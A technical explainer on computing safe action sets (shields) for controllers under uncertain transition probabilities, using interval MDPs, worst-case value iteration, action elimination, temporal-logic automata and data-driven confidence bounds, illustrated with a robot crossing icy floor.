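# Finding safe policies under adversarial model uncertainty by value iteration and action elimination

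## The problem of choosing safe actions when the model is uncertain

When a machine such as a delivery drone or satellite acts, the exact outcome is uncertain. Engineers usually calculate how likely the machine is to end up in an unsafe condition, such as a collision, with a probabilistic model. This calculation is routine when the model's probabilities are known exactly. It is harder when they are estimated from limited data and the engineer knows only a range for each one.

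*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) gives a procedure for that harder case. The procedure computes the highest probability of an unsafe outcome under any permitted way of choosing actions and any model consistent with the known ranges. It then removes the actions that raise this probability to a chosen limit, and repeats both steps until there are no more actions to remove. Another controller, possibly one that is still learning, can then choose freely from the actions that remain in each situation.

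### A robot beside a hole

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution does not depend on how the system reached the current state.

For example, a robot has to cross an icy floor to a charging dock, with a hole on the way. There are four states: the start, the edge of the hole, the hole and the dock. The hole is the unsafe state, and the robot stays in the hole or the dock once it reaches either. The numbers below are invented.

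| State | Action | Estimated chance of falling in | Bounds on that chance | Otherwise leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Detour | 1% | 0–2% | Dock |
| Start | Shortcut | 2% | 1–3% | Edge |
| Edge | Creep | 2% | 1–4% | Dock |
| Edge | Stride | 8% | 2–19% | Dock |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the most general kind, which may use the whole history of states and actions and may randomise. The general definition matters here because nobody can predict how an untrusted controller will behave.

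The policy and the probabilities together determine the violation probability, which is the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, or of reaching one within a stated number of steps (the horizon). On the estimates in the table, a robot that takes the shortcut and then creeps falls in with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%. If it strides instead, the probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08, or about 9.8%. The horizon doesn't matter here because the robot's trip ends after two moves at most, but it does matter for a machine that runs indefinitely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small risk that recurs at every step becomes a near certainty given enough time.

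Suppose the operator insists on a violation probability below 10%. On the estimates, every policy passes.

### Why one estimated model is not enough

That verdict depends heavily on the 8% figure for striding. Suppose it comes from four falls in fifty trials. If the true rate were 15%, about one in nine such series would still show four falls or fewer. The operator would then have approved a plan, the shortcut followed by a stride, that puts the robot in the hole nearly 17% of the time.

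*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested how much model uncertainty matters in practice. The experiments used simulators of a media-streaming task and two grid games, one of them a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The same kind of data was used to build two sorts of shields, which are filters that keep a controller from taking unsafe actions. One sort relied on the single most likely model, and the other on a whole set of plausible models. The shields built on sets of models met the required safety level, while the single-model shields often missed it at small to moderate sample sizes, although their controllers earned high rewards. With too few samples, however, the sets were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The measurements are also fairly coarse (15 test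 episodes, averaged over three random seeds).

The set in question is the uncertainty set: all the next-state distributions that one considers possible for a given state and action. An interval MDP is the version in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. Writing P̌ and P̂ for the bounds, the uncertainty set for state s and action a contains every distribution P that satisfies

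$$\check{P}(s,a,s') \le P(s,a,s') \le \hat{P}(s,a,s') \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') = 1.$$

The stride leads to the hole with probability between 0.02 and 0.19 and to the dock with probability between 0.81 and 0.98, and the two probabilities must add up to one. Such bounds can be estimated from samples. For example, if four of fifty strides end in a fall, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of falling is roughly 0.02 to 0.19.

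To reason about the worst case, researchers imagine an adversary who picks the distribution from each uncertainty set that is worst for safety. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game between the agent and "nature". The adversary is only a device for calculation, so the environment need not actually be hostile. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it, which can help during learning because a controller that isn't allowed to try anything can't gather the data that would narrow the interval.

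An interval MDP also lets the adversary choose probabilities separately for each state and action. The same ice probably governs both creeping and striding, so the two rates of falling would rise and fall together, but the adversary can combine rates that no real floor would show. The computed risk may therefore be too high, though it will not be too low as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. One practical reason to accept this is that finding optimal robust policies is NP-hard in general once the uncertainty is linked across states, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case.

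### One robust policy, or every action that can stay open

Ordinary robust planning looks for a single policy whose worst case is as good as possible. With π for the policy and Δ for the adversary, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Delta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\Delta}(\text{reach an unsafe state}).$$

For the robot, the answer is the detour, with a worst case of 2%. This suits a designer who intends to run that policy unchanged. It does little to help someone who already has a controller, such as a neural network that learns by trial and error to cross the floor quickly, and wants to leave it as much freedom as safety permits.

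That person needs a set of allowed actions for each state, and can assume nothing about how the controller will choose among them. So the policy has to count at its worst as well as the adversary. For a given allowed-action set A, the quantity of interest becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi \text{ within } A}\ \max_{\Delta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\Delta}(\text{reach an unsafe state from } s).$$

This is the worst-case value of state s. The matching figure for a single action is its Q-value, the worst-case violation probability of taking that action now, given the values of the states it may lead to:

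$$Q(s,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'),$$

where 𝒫(s,a) is the uncertainty set. The adversary picks P here, and the controller then gets the worst allowed action, so V(s) is the largest Q-value among the actions allowed in s.

Leaving choices open weakens the guarantee. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that moves between four locations, where a second robot may get in its way. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5. A controller that may use either can guarantee only an average of at most 5 moves, but it can adapt if a route closes or someone adds a constraint at run time.

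Allowing a set of safe actions can leave much more choice than fixing a single robust policy. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compared a single robust policy with the largest set of allowed actions they could find for the same requirement. In states with more than one available action, the single policy allowed about 26% of the actions on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, while the set allowed 98–99%. On an obstacle-navigation problem, the figures were about 24% and 67–74%. Greater uncertainty can reduce the number of allowed actions. In a small example from the same paper, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65 and can use a fast or a medium action. Both actions are allowed when every probability is uncertain by ±0.05, but only the fast one is allowed at ±0.1.

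Many shields make more lenient assumptions about future behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) rates an action by the lowest violation probability that any later behaviour could still achieve, which in effect assumes that the controller will be careful from then on. An example from Könighofer and colleagues shows the problem. A system passes through four states in a row, and in each one action A is harmless while action B carries a 10% chance of disaster. The limit is 10% over the four steps, so a controller may take B once. Yet in every state B looks acceptable if one assumes the controller will take A from then on. A shield that reasons this way and keeps no record of past risk allows B all four times, and a controller that takes it each time meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Assuming the worst-case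 policy rules this out, but it also forbids some actions that a careful controller could have used safely.

### The threshold, the safe set and the procedure

The controller must keep the violation probability below a threshold p, which is 10% for the robot. The safe set contains the states whose worst-case value under the final allowed-action set is below p. From any of these states, every policy that uses only allowed actions keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below p, whatever the adversary does.

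In some states, every action may fail to meet the safety threshold. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield is then formally impossible and that the practical option is to relax the requirement. Reed and Lahijanian instead keep the least dangerous action as a fallback, so the controller always has an action available. They remove the state from the safe set and give no safety guarantee for the fallback action.

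The whole procedure fits in five sentences:

1. Allow every action in every state, and give unsafe states the value 1 and all other states the value 0.
2. Compute the Q-value of each allowed action, with the adversary choosing the worst distribution.
3. Remove every action whose Q-value is p or more, except that a state with no passing action keeps its least dangerous one.
4. If any action has gone, reset the values and start again with the smaller set; otherwise give each state the largest Q-value among its remaining actions and return to the second step.
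5. Stop when no more actions go and the values have settled, and read off the safe set.

In the robot example, the algorithm removes the stride immediately because its worst-case risk is 19%. After the restart, the edge has a value of 4%, achieved by creeping, and the shortcut has a Q-value of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04, or 6.9%. The algorithm keeps both the shortcut and the detour. If the stride were still available, the shortcut's worst-case risk would be 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.19, about 21%. The values need resetting after each removal because an action's risk depends on what the controller may do afterwards.

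If the upper bound for creeping were 12% instead of 4%, both actions at the edge would fail the safety test. The algorithm would keep creeping as the fallback, but the edge would be outside the safe set. The shortcut would then have a worst-case risk of 14.6%, so the algorithm would eliminate it too, and the robot could only take the detour.

Reed and Lahijanian hold that the final set is the largest possible, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it "sound but overly conservative".

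### Where the procedure comes from

In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced interval MDPs under the name "bounded parameter MDPs", defining them as sets of exact MDPs that share states and actions and satisfy upper and lower bounds on transition probabilities and rewards. They intended the bounds to represent either uncertainty about the parameters or, in aggregation, the differences between detailed states that a modeller combines into one.

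The early theory relied on discounting, which gives later rewards less weight and so guarantees that value iteration, the repeated updating of state values, converges. Discounting does not suit safety problems, because a fall into the hole matters as much on the hundredth step as on the first. In *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) removed the discount and proved that value iteration still converges when the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching a given set of states. Finding the maximum probability of reaching the unsafe states is a problem of this kind.

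Shields came from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied them to learning controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects an unsafe choice, and it intervenes only where safety requires it. Because the shield allows no violations, it may leave no permissible action in a random environment. Jansen and colleagues used probabilities and allowed a small risk, but their guarantee held only for the model they had estimated.

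In October 2024, Reed and Lahijanian combined the two lines of work. They learned the behaviour of an unknown system from data, enclosed it in an interval MDP and computed a shield from that MDP. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published their own shield for robust MDPs in June 2026, they knew of no other. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues built on a different robust shield for interval MDPs, which Galesloot and others had designed for learning from a fixed dataset.

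## Stating what counts as unsafe and bounding the transition probabilities

The procedure needs a set of unsafe states and an uncertainty set for every state and action. Both were easy to specify in the icy floor example, because the hole was a single state and the bounds were invented. Real safety rules often concern the order of events, and real bounds have to come from data. Mistakes in either input are serious, because the later calculation uses both as given and cannot detect errors in them.

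### From a safety rule to unsafe states

A designer can express the rule "never touch an obstacle" by marking certain places as unsafe. That doesn't work for "don't go to the charger while wet", because the charger is safe for a dry robot but unsafe for a wet one.

Reed and Lahijanian write both kinds of rule in safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its basic pieces are labels that are true or false in each state, such as w for "the robot is in the wet area". Formulas combine labels with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ○ (at the next step) and □ (at every step from now on). Two abbreviations have a time limit. □^≤3 p means p holds now and for the next three steps, and p U^≤3 q means q happens within three steps and p holds at every step before that.

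The word "safe" restricts the language to rules whose violation always shows up in finite time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define this through bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a history that no continuation can repair. For a rule against collisions, any history that ends in a collision is a bad prefix. "Reach the dock within fifty steps" is also a safety rule, but "eventually reach the dock" is not, because a robot that has wandered for a thousand steps may still get there.

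In Reed and Lahijanian's example, a robot travels back and forth between a reward zone and a charging station. The reward zone lies inside a wet area, there is a drying area elsewhere, and a wet robot dries by itself in three time steps. With c for the charging station, d for the drying area and b for obstacles and everything outside the arena, the rule is

$$\varphi = \Box\Big(w \rightarrow \big((\neg c\ \mathcal{U}^{\le 3}\, d) \vee (\Box^{\le 3}\neg c)\big)\Big) \wedge \Box(\neg b).$$

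Whenever the robot is in the wet area, it must either visit the drying area within three steps and stay off the charger until it does, or stay off the charger for three steps. It must also never be in b.

Two kinds of history break this rule: those that include b, and those in which the robot reaches the charger within three steps of being in the wet area without having visited the drying area in between. A deterministic finite automaton can recognise both. This is a machine with finitely many states that moves from one to another as each label arrives. If the labelled areas don't overlap, five states are enough:

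| Current state | Wet area | Drying area | Charger | Obstacle or outside | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet-3 | Dry | Dry | Violated | Dry |
| Wet-3 | Wet-3 | Dry | Violated | Violated | Wet-2 |
| Wet-2 | Wet-3 | Dry | Violated | Violated | Wet-1 |
| Wet-1 | Wet-3 | Dry | Violated | Violated | Dry |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The number in a state's name is how many more steps the charger remains off limits. A robot that leaves the wet area, spends two steps on open floor and then drives onto the charger goes through Wet-3, Wet-2 and Wet-1 to Violated. If it had spent a third step on open floor first, it would have been dry.

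The next step is to join this automaton to the model. A state of the product is a pair (q, z), where q is the robot's position and z the automaton's state. The probability bounds carry over unchanged:

$$\check{P}\big((q,z),a,(q',z')\big) = \begin{cases}\check{P}(q,a,q') & \text{if } z' \text{ is the automaton's next state after } z \text{ and the label of } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

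and likewise for the upper bounds. The unsafe states are all the pairs whose second part is Violated. Breaking a rule about the past has become reaching a set of states, which is the problem that the rest of the procedure solves. The same position now appears five times, so the final allowed-action set can permit a step onto the charger at (position, Dry) and forbid it at (position, Wet-2). The price is a model five times as large, and a rule with a longer time limit generally needs more automaton states. The controller's software must also keep track of the automaton while the robot runs.

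Reed and Lahijanian advance the automaton on the label of the region that the robot leaves, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the region that it enters. Over an unlimited horizon, both conventions give the same violation probability, provided that the second also feeds the automaton the starting region's label. With a limited horizon, the choice can cause an error of one step, because Reed and Lahijanian's convention registers a violation one step late.

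An engineer can also choose by hand which past events the state records. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, do this for software agents that act by calling tools such as "write" or "delete". Their state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has already issued a destructive call. The list must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Otherwise, one state covers situations with different risks, and there is no single transition probability to estimate.

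### Intervals from counts

The simplest data come from trying an action n times in a state and counting how often each next state follows. If a particular next state followed m times, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability has ends that solve

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\check{P}^{\,i}(1-\check{P})^{n-i}=\frac{\tau}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\hat{P}^{\,i}(1-\hat{P})^{n-i}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

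with P̌ = 0 when m = 0 and P̂ = 1 when m = n. The upper end is the probability at which a count as low as m would be a freak result, with a chance of only τ/2. The interval contains the true probability with probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of the samples. The stride's bounds on the icy floor, 0.02 to 0.19, are such an interval with τ = 0.05.

The guarantee requires every interval in the model to be correct. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. The usual method is therefore to choose an overall failure probability δ and give each combination of state, action and next state an equal share, τ = δ/|S × A × S|, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025)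 had 8,199 transitions and gave each one a failure probability of 0.05/10,000, so that the whole model is correct with probability at least 0.95. With that failure probability, four falls in fifty samples give an interval of about 0.002 to 0.37, so fifty samples are far too few for a model of that size.

Counts can never show that a transition is impossible. If none of n tries led to a state, the upper bound on its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n), which is about 7% for fifty tries at τ = 0.05 and never reaches zero. Without further knowledge, any action might therefore lead to any state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this by assuming either that the designer knows in advance which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 and the lower bounds of the next states seen so far add up to 0.96. If the intervals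 are correct, an unseen next state could have probability at most 0.04, which is below the minimum, so no such state exists. The samples cannot confirm the assumed minimum.

### L1 balls from logs

Logs of ordinary operation are often easier to get than controlled trials. Baheri and Wei build their uncertainty sets from such logs, and they put one set around the whole next-state distribution in place of a separate interval for each probability. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The set for a state and action contains every distribution over the possible next states whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most

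$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here n is the number of samples for that state and action, k the number of possible next states, R the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ the overall failure probability. The formula comes from an inequality by Weissman and colleagues. It states that the observed frequencies are at least η away from the true distribution with probability at most (2^k − 2)e^(−nη²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ/R and solving for η gives β.

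With n = 1,000, k = 3, R = 200 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 24,000 ≈ 10.09 and the radius is about 0.142. The adversary can move up to half of that, 0.071, in probability to the most dangerous next state, because the radius counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. With the other values fixed, four times as many samples halve the radius, a hundred times as many state-action pairs raise it only to 0.171, and fifty possible next states instead of three raise it to 0.293.

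For rare dangers, the L1 ball is much looser than separate intervals. If none of the 1,000 samples ended in the hole, the ball still lets the adversary send the robot there 7.1% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson intervals with the same δ, split over the 600 transitions, allow about 1.0%. For an outcome that happens half the time, the two methods give similar bounds, roughly ±0.06 for the interval and ±0.07 for the ball. The threshold on violations is usually small, so the difference for rare dangers can determine whether an action is eliminated.

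Both formulas assume that n was fixed before sampling began. In a log, the controller decides how often to try an action, and its decision may depend on how earlier tries went. Suppose a program makes a call that fails 50% of the time, and retries once if the first call fails. Half of all such logs show no failures in one call, a quarter show one in two, and a quarter show two in two. The logged failure rate averages 37.5%, which is below the true rate of 50%. A confidence bound for a fixed sample size does not account for this bias.

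Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by choosing a sample size n for each state and action before anyone looks at the data, then using exactly the first n recorded outcomes. Whether a try counts is settled before its outcome happens, so the controller can't influence which outcomes are included. Their proof uses the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which allows each draw to depend on the past, whereas Weissman's inequality requires independent draws. Fixing n in advance would also make Clopper-Pearson intervals valid, provided the state records everything relevant. Choosing n after seeing the counts would bring the problem back. For a log that already exists, Baheri and Wei recommend holding back part of the data or using confidence bounds that are valid at every sample size simultaneously.

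The sample budget wastes data. In the grid test, 12,000 episodes of 16 steps gave a budget of 672 samples per state and action, and the resulting shield forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs. Using every sample would have reduced this to 25.5%.

An action that appears too rarely in the log to meet its budget gets the set of all distributions over its possible next states. Lowering the budget to match the log would be unsound, since the controller may have stopped trying the action because of what happened. The adversary can then send the system to the worst possible next state with certainty, so the action's Q-value equals the highest value among its possible next states. The procedure removes the action if even one of those states is too dangerous and keeps it if all of them are safe. The log therefore need not contain any accidents, whereas a model that uses observed frequencies as probabilities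 gives an unseen accident a probability of zero.

All of this relies on the list of possible next states being complete. If the designer forgets that the shortcut can end in the hole, every distribution in the set gives the hole zero probability, so the adversary can't choose it and more data won't help. Adding a next state that never occurs is harmless apart from the larger k, so a designer who is unsure whether a state can occur should include it.

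Two refinements allow for transition probabilities that aren't quite fixed. Baheri and Wei consider a state that omits a minor influence, so that the true distribution varies with the history by up to η in L1 distance. Adding η to every radius restores the guarantee and raises the computed risk by at most η/2 per step. With η = 0.01 and 16 steps, that is up to 8 percentage points, most of a 10% threshold. Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, treat a system whose probabilities drift from one run to the next. Their set must cover both the drift and the sampling error. In both methods, the engineer must supply a limit on the variation.

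### Intervals from regression over a partition

A satellite's battery charge or a robot's position varies continuously, so no exact state comes up often enough to count. Reed and Lahijanian instead learn a function from the data and cut the space into finitely many regions, which become the states of the interval MDP. One extra region stands for everything outside the arena, so that the list of next states is complete. They assume that the system follows

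$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k) + v_k,$$

where f is unknown and the noise v is never larger than a known limit σ_v. The limit is necessary for rules that must hold forever, because noise of unlimited size would push the system out of any bounded arena sooner or later.

They estimate f with Gaussian-process regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar points. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large far from it. In deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms the inputs so that the kernel compares more informative features.

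Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, supply the bound on the prediction error. At any point x, the distance between the prediction and f(x) is at most

$$\epsilon(x,\tau) = \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-\gamma} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda_x}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\tau}}$$

with probability at least 1 − τ over the noise in the data. The first term is the error that would remain with noise-free data. B is an assumed limit on how complicated f is, measured with the kernel, and γ is a correction computed from the data. The second term comes from the noise in the samples, and λ_x measures how strongly that noise can sway the prediction at x.

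The new bound is far tighter than earlier ones. On a two-dimensional linear system with a deep kernel and τ = 0.05, it averaged 0.15 over 10,000 test points, compared with 3.66 for a 2017 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The actual error was 0.04. The comparison somewhat favours the new bound, because the older one also covers less restricted noise and holds for all points at once.

Both bounds hold only if B is large enough, and no data set can prove that it is. Deep kernels add another problem, because the second term is valid only if the noise in the samples did not influence the kernel. For their two-dimensional examples, Reed and Lahijanian trained the network on all 1,000 points for each action and used 100 points for the predictions. If those 100 were among the 1,000, their noise did influence the kernel. Using separate data for training and prediction would avoid this.

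In an invented example of how the interval for one transition arises, a robot moves along a corridor. The learned function predicts that a forward move takes the robot from its current region to between 0.50 and 0.60 metres. The noise is uniform between −0.10 and 0.10 metres, and every position from 0.66 metres onwards is unsafe.

- **Partition.** The robot's exact position within its region is unknown. If the move leads to 0.50, the noise can't carry the robot into the unsafe part. If it leads to 0.60, the noise does so with probability 0.20. The interval is already 0 to 0.20.
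- **Noise.** The calculation cuts the range of the noise into pieces, here four with probability 0.25 each, and counts a piece in full if any point in it could lead to the unsafe part. Only the piece from 0.05 to 0.10 could, so the upper bound becomes 0.25.
- **Learning error.** Suppose the prediction may be off by 0.02. The calculation widens the unsafe part to start at 0.64, the noise piece from 0 to 0.05 can now reach it, and the upper bound jumps to 0.50.

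For the lower bound, the calculation shrinks the target region by the error and counts only the pieces of noise that land entirely inside it. No piece does here, so the lower bound stays at zero. More data reduce the learning error, and finer cuts reduce the other two. But finer cuts take a lot of computation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

An interval MDP loses some information even when f is known exactly. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions, where the system lands in one of the last two with probability at least 1/5. Each of the two has a lower bound of zero, so the adversary in the interval MDP can avoid both. The set of distributions that satisfy the intervals still contains the true one, but it also contains some that the system could never produce. Adding bounds on the probability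 of reaching groups of regions removes many of these.

Nazeri and colleagues bound the transition probabilities without regression. They assume a known limit on how fast f can change (a Lipschitz constant) and draw a box around each observed next position, large enough to contain every place the system could have reached from elsewhere in the same region under the same noise. The number of boxes entirely inside a target region gives the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the number that touch it gives the upper bound. The method needs 200 million samples for a car with two coordinates.

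### Two ways to account for the learning error

The regression bound can fail with a small probability τ, and Reed and Lahijanian account for this in every interval. With n dimensions, they take the chance that the bound holds in all of them to be ρ = (1 − τ)ⁿ. They multiply each lower bound by ρ, and any piece of noise that would otherwise add nothing to the upper bound now adds a share 1 − ρ of its probability. In the corridor, with τ = 0.05 and one dimension, the upper bound rises from 0.50 to 0.525. The earlier *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) also includes the regression error in the transition bounds of its interval MDP. This approach is appealing because it gives a single violation probability, with no separate confidence level.

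The alternative is to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the whole data set, every uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues use this approach, as do Baheri and Wei. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) also uses it, and learns the next-state distribution directly. The final claim then includes both a violation probability and a confidence level.

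The two are not interchangeable, because the function f is fixed. Once the data are in, the regression bound for a region either holds at every visit or fails at every visit. Building τ into each transition instead treats failure as an independent event at each step. Suppose a robot passes through one region twenty times, with τ = 0.01, and that it is safe if the bound holds there and crashes if the bound fails. Building τ into each transition gives a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, about 18%, but the true risk is zero for at least 99% of data sets and 100% for the rest.

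It still works as an average over data sets in this case, since the average risk is at most 1%. That interpretation is harder to justify when the robot passes through twenty different regions, each with its own 1% chance of a failed bound. If the failures never coincide, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 20%, which is more than the 18% given by the built-in calculation. That calculation is right if the failures are independent, but nobody has shown that they are, and the bounds all come from the same data. Multiplying the chances for the n dimensions makes a similar assumption, though it matters less.

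A further problem is that the procedure keeps actions with low computed risk, so it tends to keep those that look safe only because their regression bounds failed. Baheri and Wei point out that a single statement covering all the sets solves this. If every set contains the true transition probabilities, the computed risk is valid for any shield, including one chosen with the same data.

Reed and Lahijanian write that their construction "ensures that the IMDP abstraction contains the true MDP". That is true if all the regression bounds hold. If the bound for the corridor fails, the true probability could be 0.9, which lies outside an interval with an upper end of 0.525.

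Switching to a single confidence statement would take some care, because the error bound of Reed and colleagues holds for one point at a time. To cover a region, they take the largest value of ε(x, τ) within it. This radius is big enough for each point separately, but the bound may fail at different points for different data sets, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the region can exceed τ. Jackson and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, which covers all points together. Reed and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with certainty at every point if B is correct, but it is looser, averaging 0.36 on the two-dimensional system, compared with 0.15 for the probabilistic bound, and 1.48 compared with 0.46 on a five-dimensional car.

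If the probabilistic bound did hold across each whole region, combining the statements would loosen the error bound fairly little. Reed and Lahijanian's largest model has 51,450 states, 35 actions and six dimensions, so there are about 10.8 million statements. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.05 among them makes the bound's noise term about 2.3 times as large as it would be for a single statement with failure probability 0.05. The other term doesn't change, and the factor ρ drops out of the intervals.

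## Computing the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome

Once every state and action has an uncertainty set, value iteration can compute the worst-case value V for a given allowed-action set A. The set A stays fixed throughout this section, and the full procedure simply repeats the calculation after each removal. At the start, V₀ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Value iteration then sweeps over all the states again and again. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

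$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_k(s').$$

After k sweeps, V_k(s) is the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. For the robot on the ice, with all actions allowed, the first sweep gives the edge a value of 0.19 (from striding) and the start a value of 0.03 (from the shortcut). The second sweep raises the start's value to the 0.21 found earlier, and the third changes nothing because no trip takes more than two moves.

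The worst case includes the controller's choices, so both operations in this formula are maxima, and a single opponent can choose both the action and the distribution. This removes some difficulties found in the literature on robust planning. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, study interval MDPs in exactly this form.

### Finding the worst distribution

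The inner maximum is over infinitely many distributions, but when each transition probability is constrained to an interval, a simple procedure finds the worst one. It sorts the possible next states by their current V, riskiest first, and assigns each its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound before moving on to the next, until none is left.

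Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 1, 0.4 and 0. The lower bounds in the table below add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of the probability to assign. The riskiest state gets 0.15 of that, which brings it to its upper bound, and the middle state gets the remaining 0.20.

| Value of next state | Bounds on its probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
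| 0.4 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.36** | **0.15** |

The best case is found by assigning the spare probability to the safest state first. It isn't needed to compute V, but the gap between the best case of 0.15 and the worst case of 0.36 shows how much of the risk comes from not knowing the model.

The rule is correct by an exchange argument. Suppose another distribution gives a riskier state less than its upper bound and a safer state more than its lower bound. Moving a small probability ε from the safer state to the riskier one changes the expected value by ε times the difference in their values, which is never negative. Repeating such moves produces the rule's distribution without ever lowering the expected value.

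According to Haddad and Monmege, one action takes O(|S| log |S|) operations for |S| states, mostly for sorting. The order depends only on V, so one sort can be reused for every action in a sweep, and each action then needs a single pass over its possible next states. Reed and Lahijanian use the same ordering. Trying every corner of the uncertainty set, meaning every distribution that isn't a mixture of two others in the set, quickly becomes impractical. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes sets with 2k + 1 possible next states and (2k + 1) times "2k choose k" corners. With 21 next states, that is about 3.9 million corners for a single action.

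A similar rule works for L1 balls. With a radius of β, the adversary does the most harm by adding β/2 to the probability of the riskiest next state, or as much as brings it to 1, and taking the same amount from the others, starting with the safest. The same three next states have observed frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With a radius of 0.142, as in the earlier example with 1,000 samples, the adversary moves 0.071 from the safest state to the riskiest, which raises the expected value from 0.22 to 0.291. If the safest state had a frequency of only 0.05, the remaining 0.021 would come from the middle one. The computation again takes one sort and one pass.

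Other uncertainty sets take more computation. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) shows that the inner step takes polynomial time for balls in other norms and for any set described by linear inequalities, using a linear program for the latter. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) uses balls in the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability moves and how far. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues also solve linear programs, and a tailored algorithm made their calculation about a hundred times faster than their earlier version.

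### Why the sweeps converge, and to what

One sweep applies an operator T, so V_{k+1} = TV_k. If U ≤ W at every state, then TU ≤ TW, because the average of U under any distribution is at most the average of W. Since V₀ is 0 wherever it isn't fixed at 1, V₀ ≤ V₁, and applying T to both sides k times gives V_k ≤ V_{k+1}. The values can't exceed 1, so they converge to a limit V_∞. Applying T never increases the maximum difference between two value functions, so T is continuous and V_∞ is a fixed point, meaning TV_∞ = V_∞.

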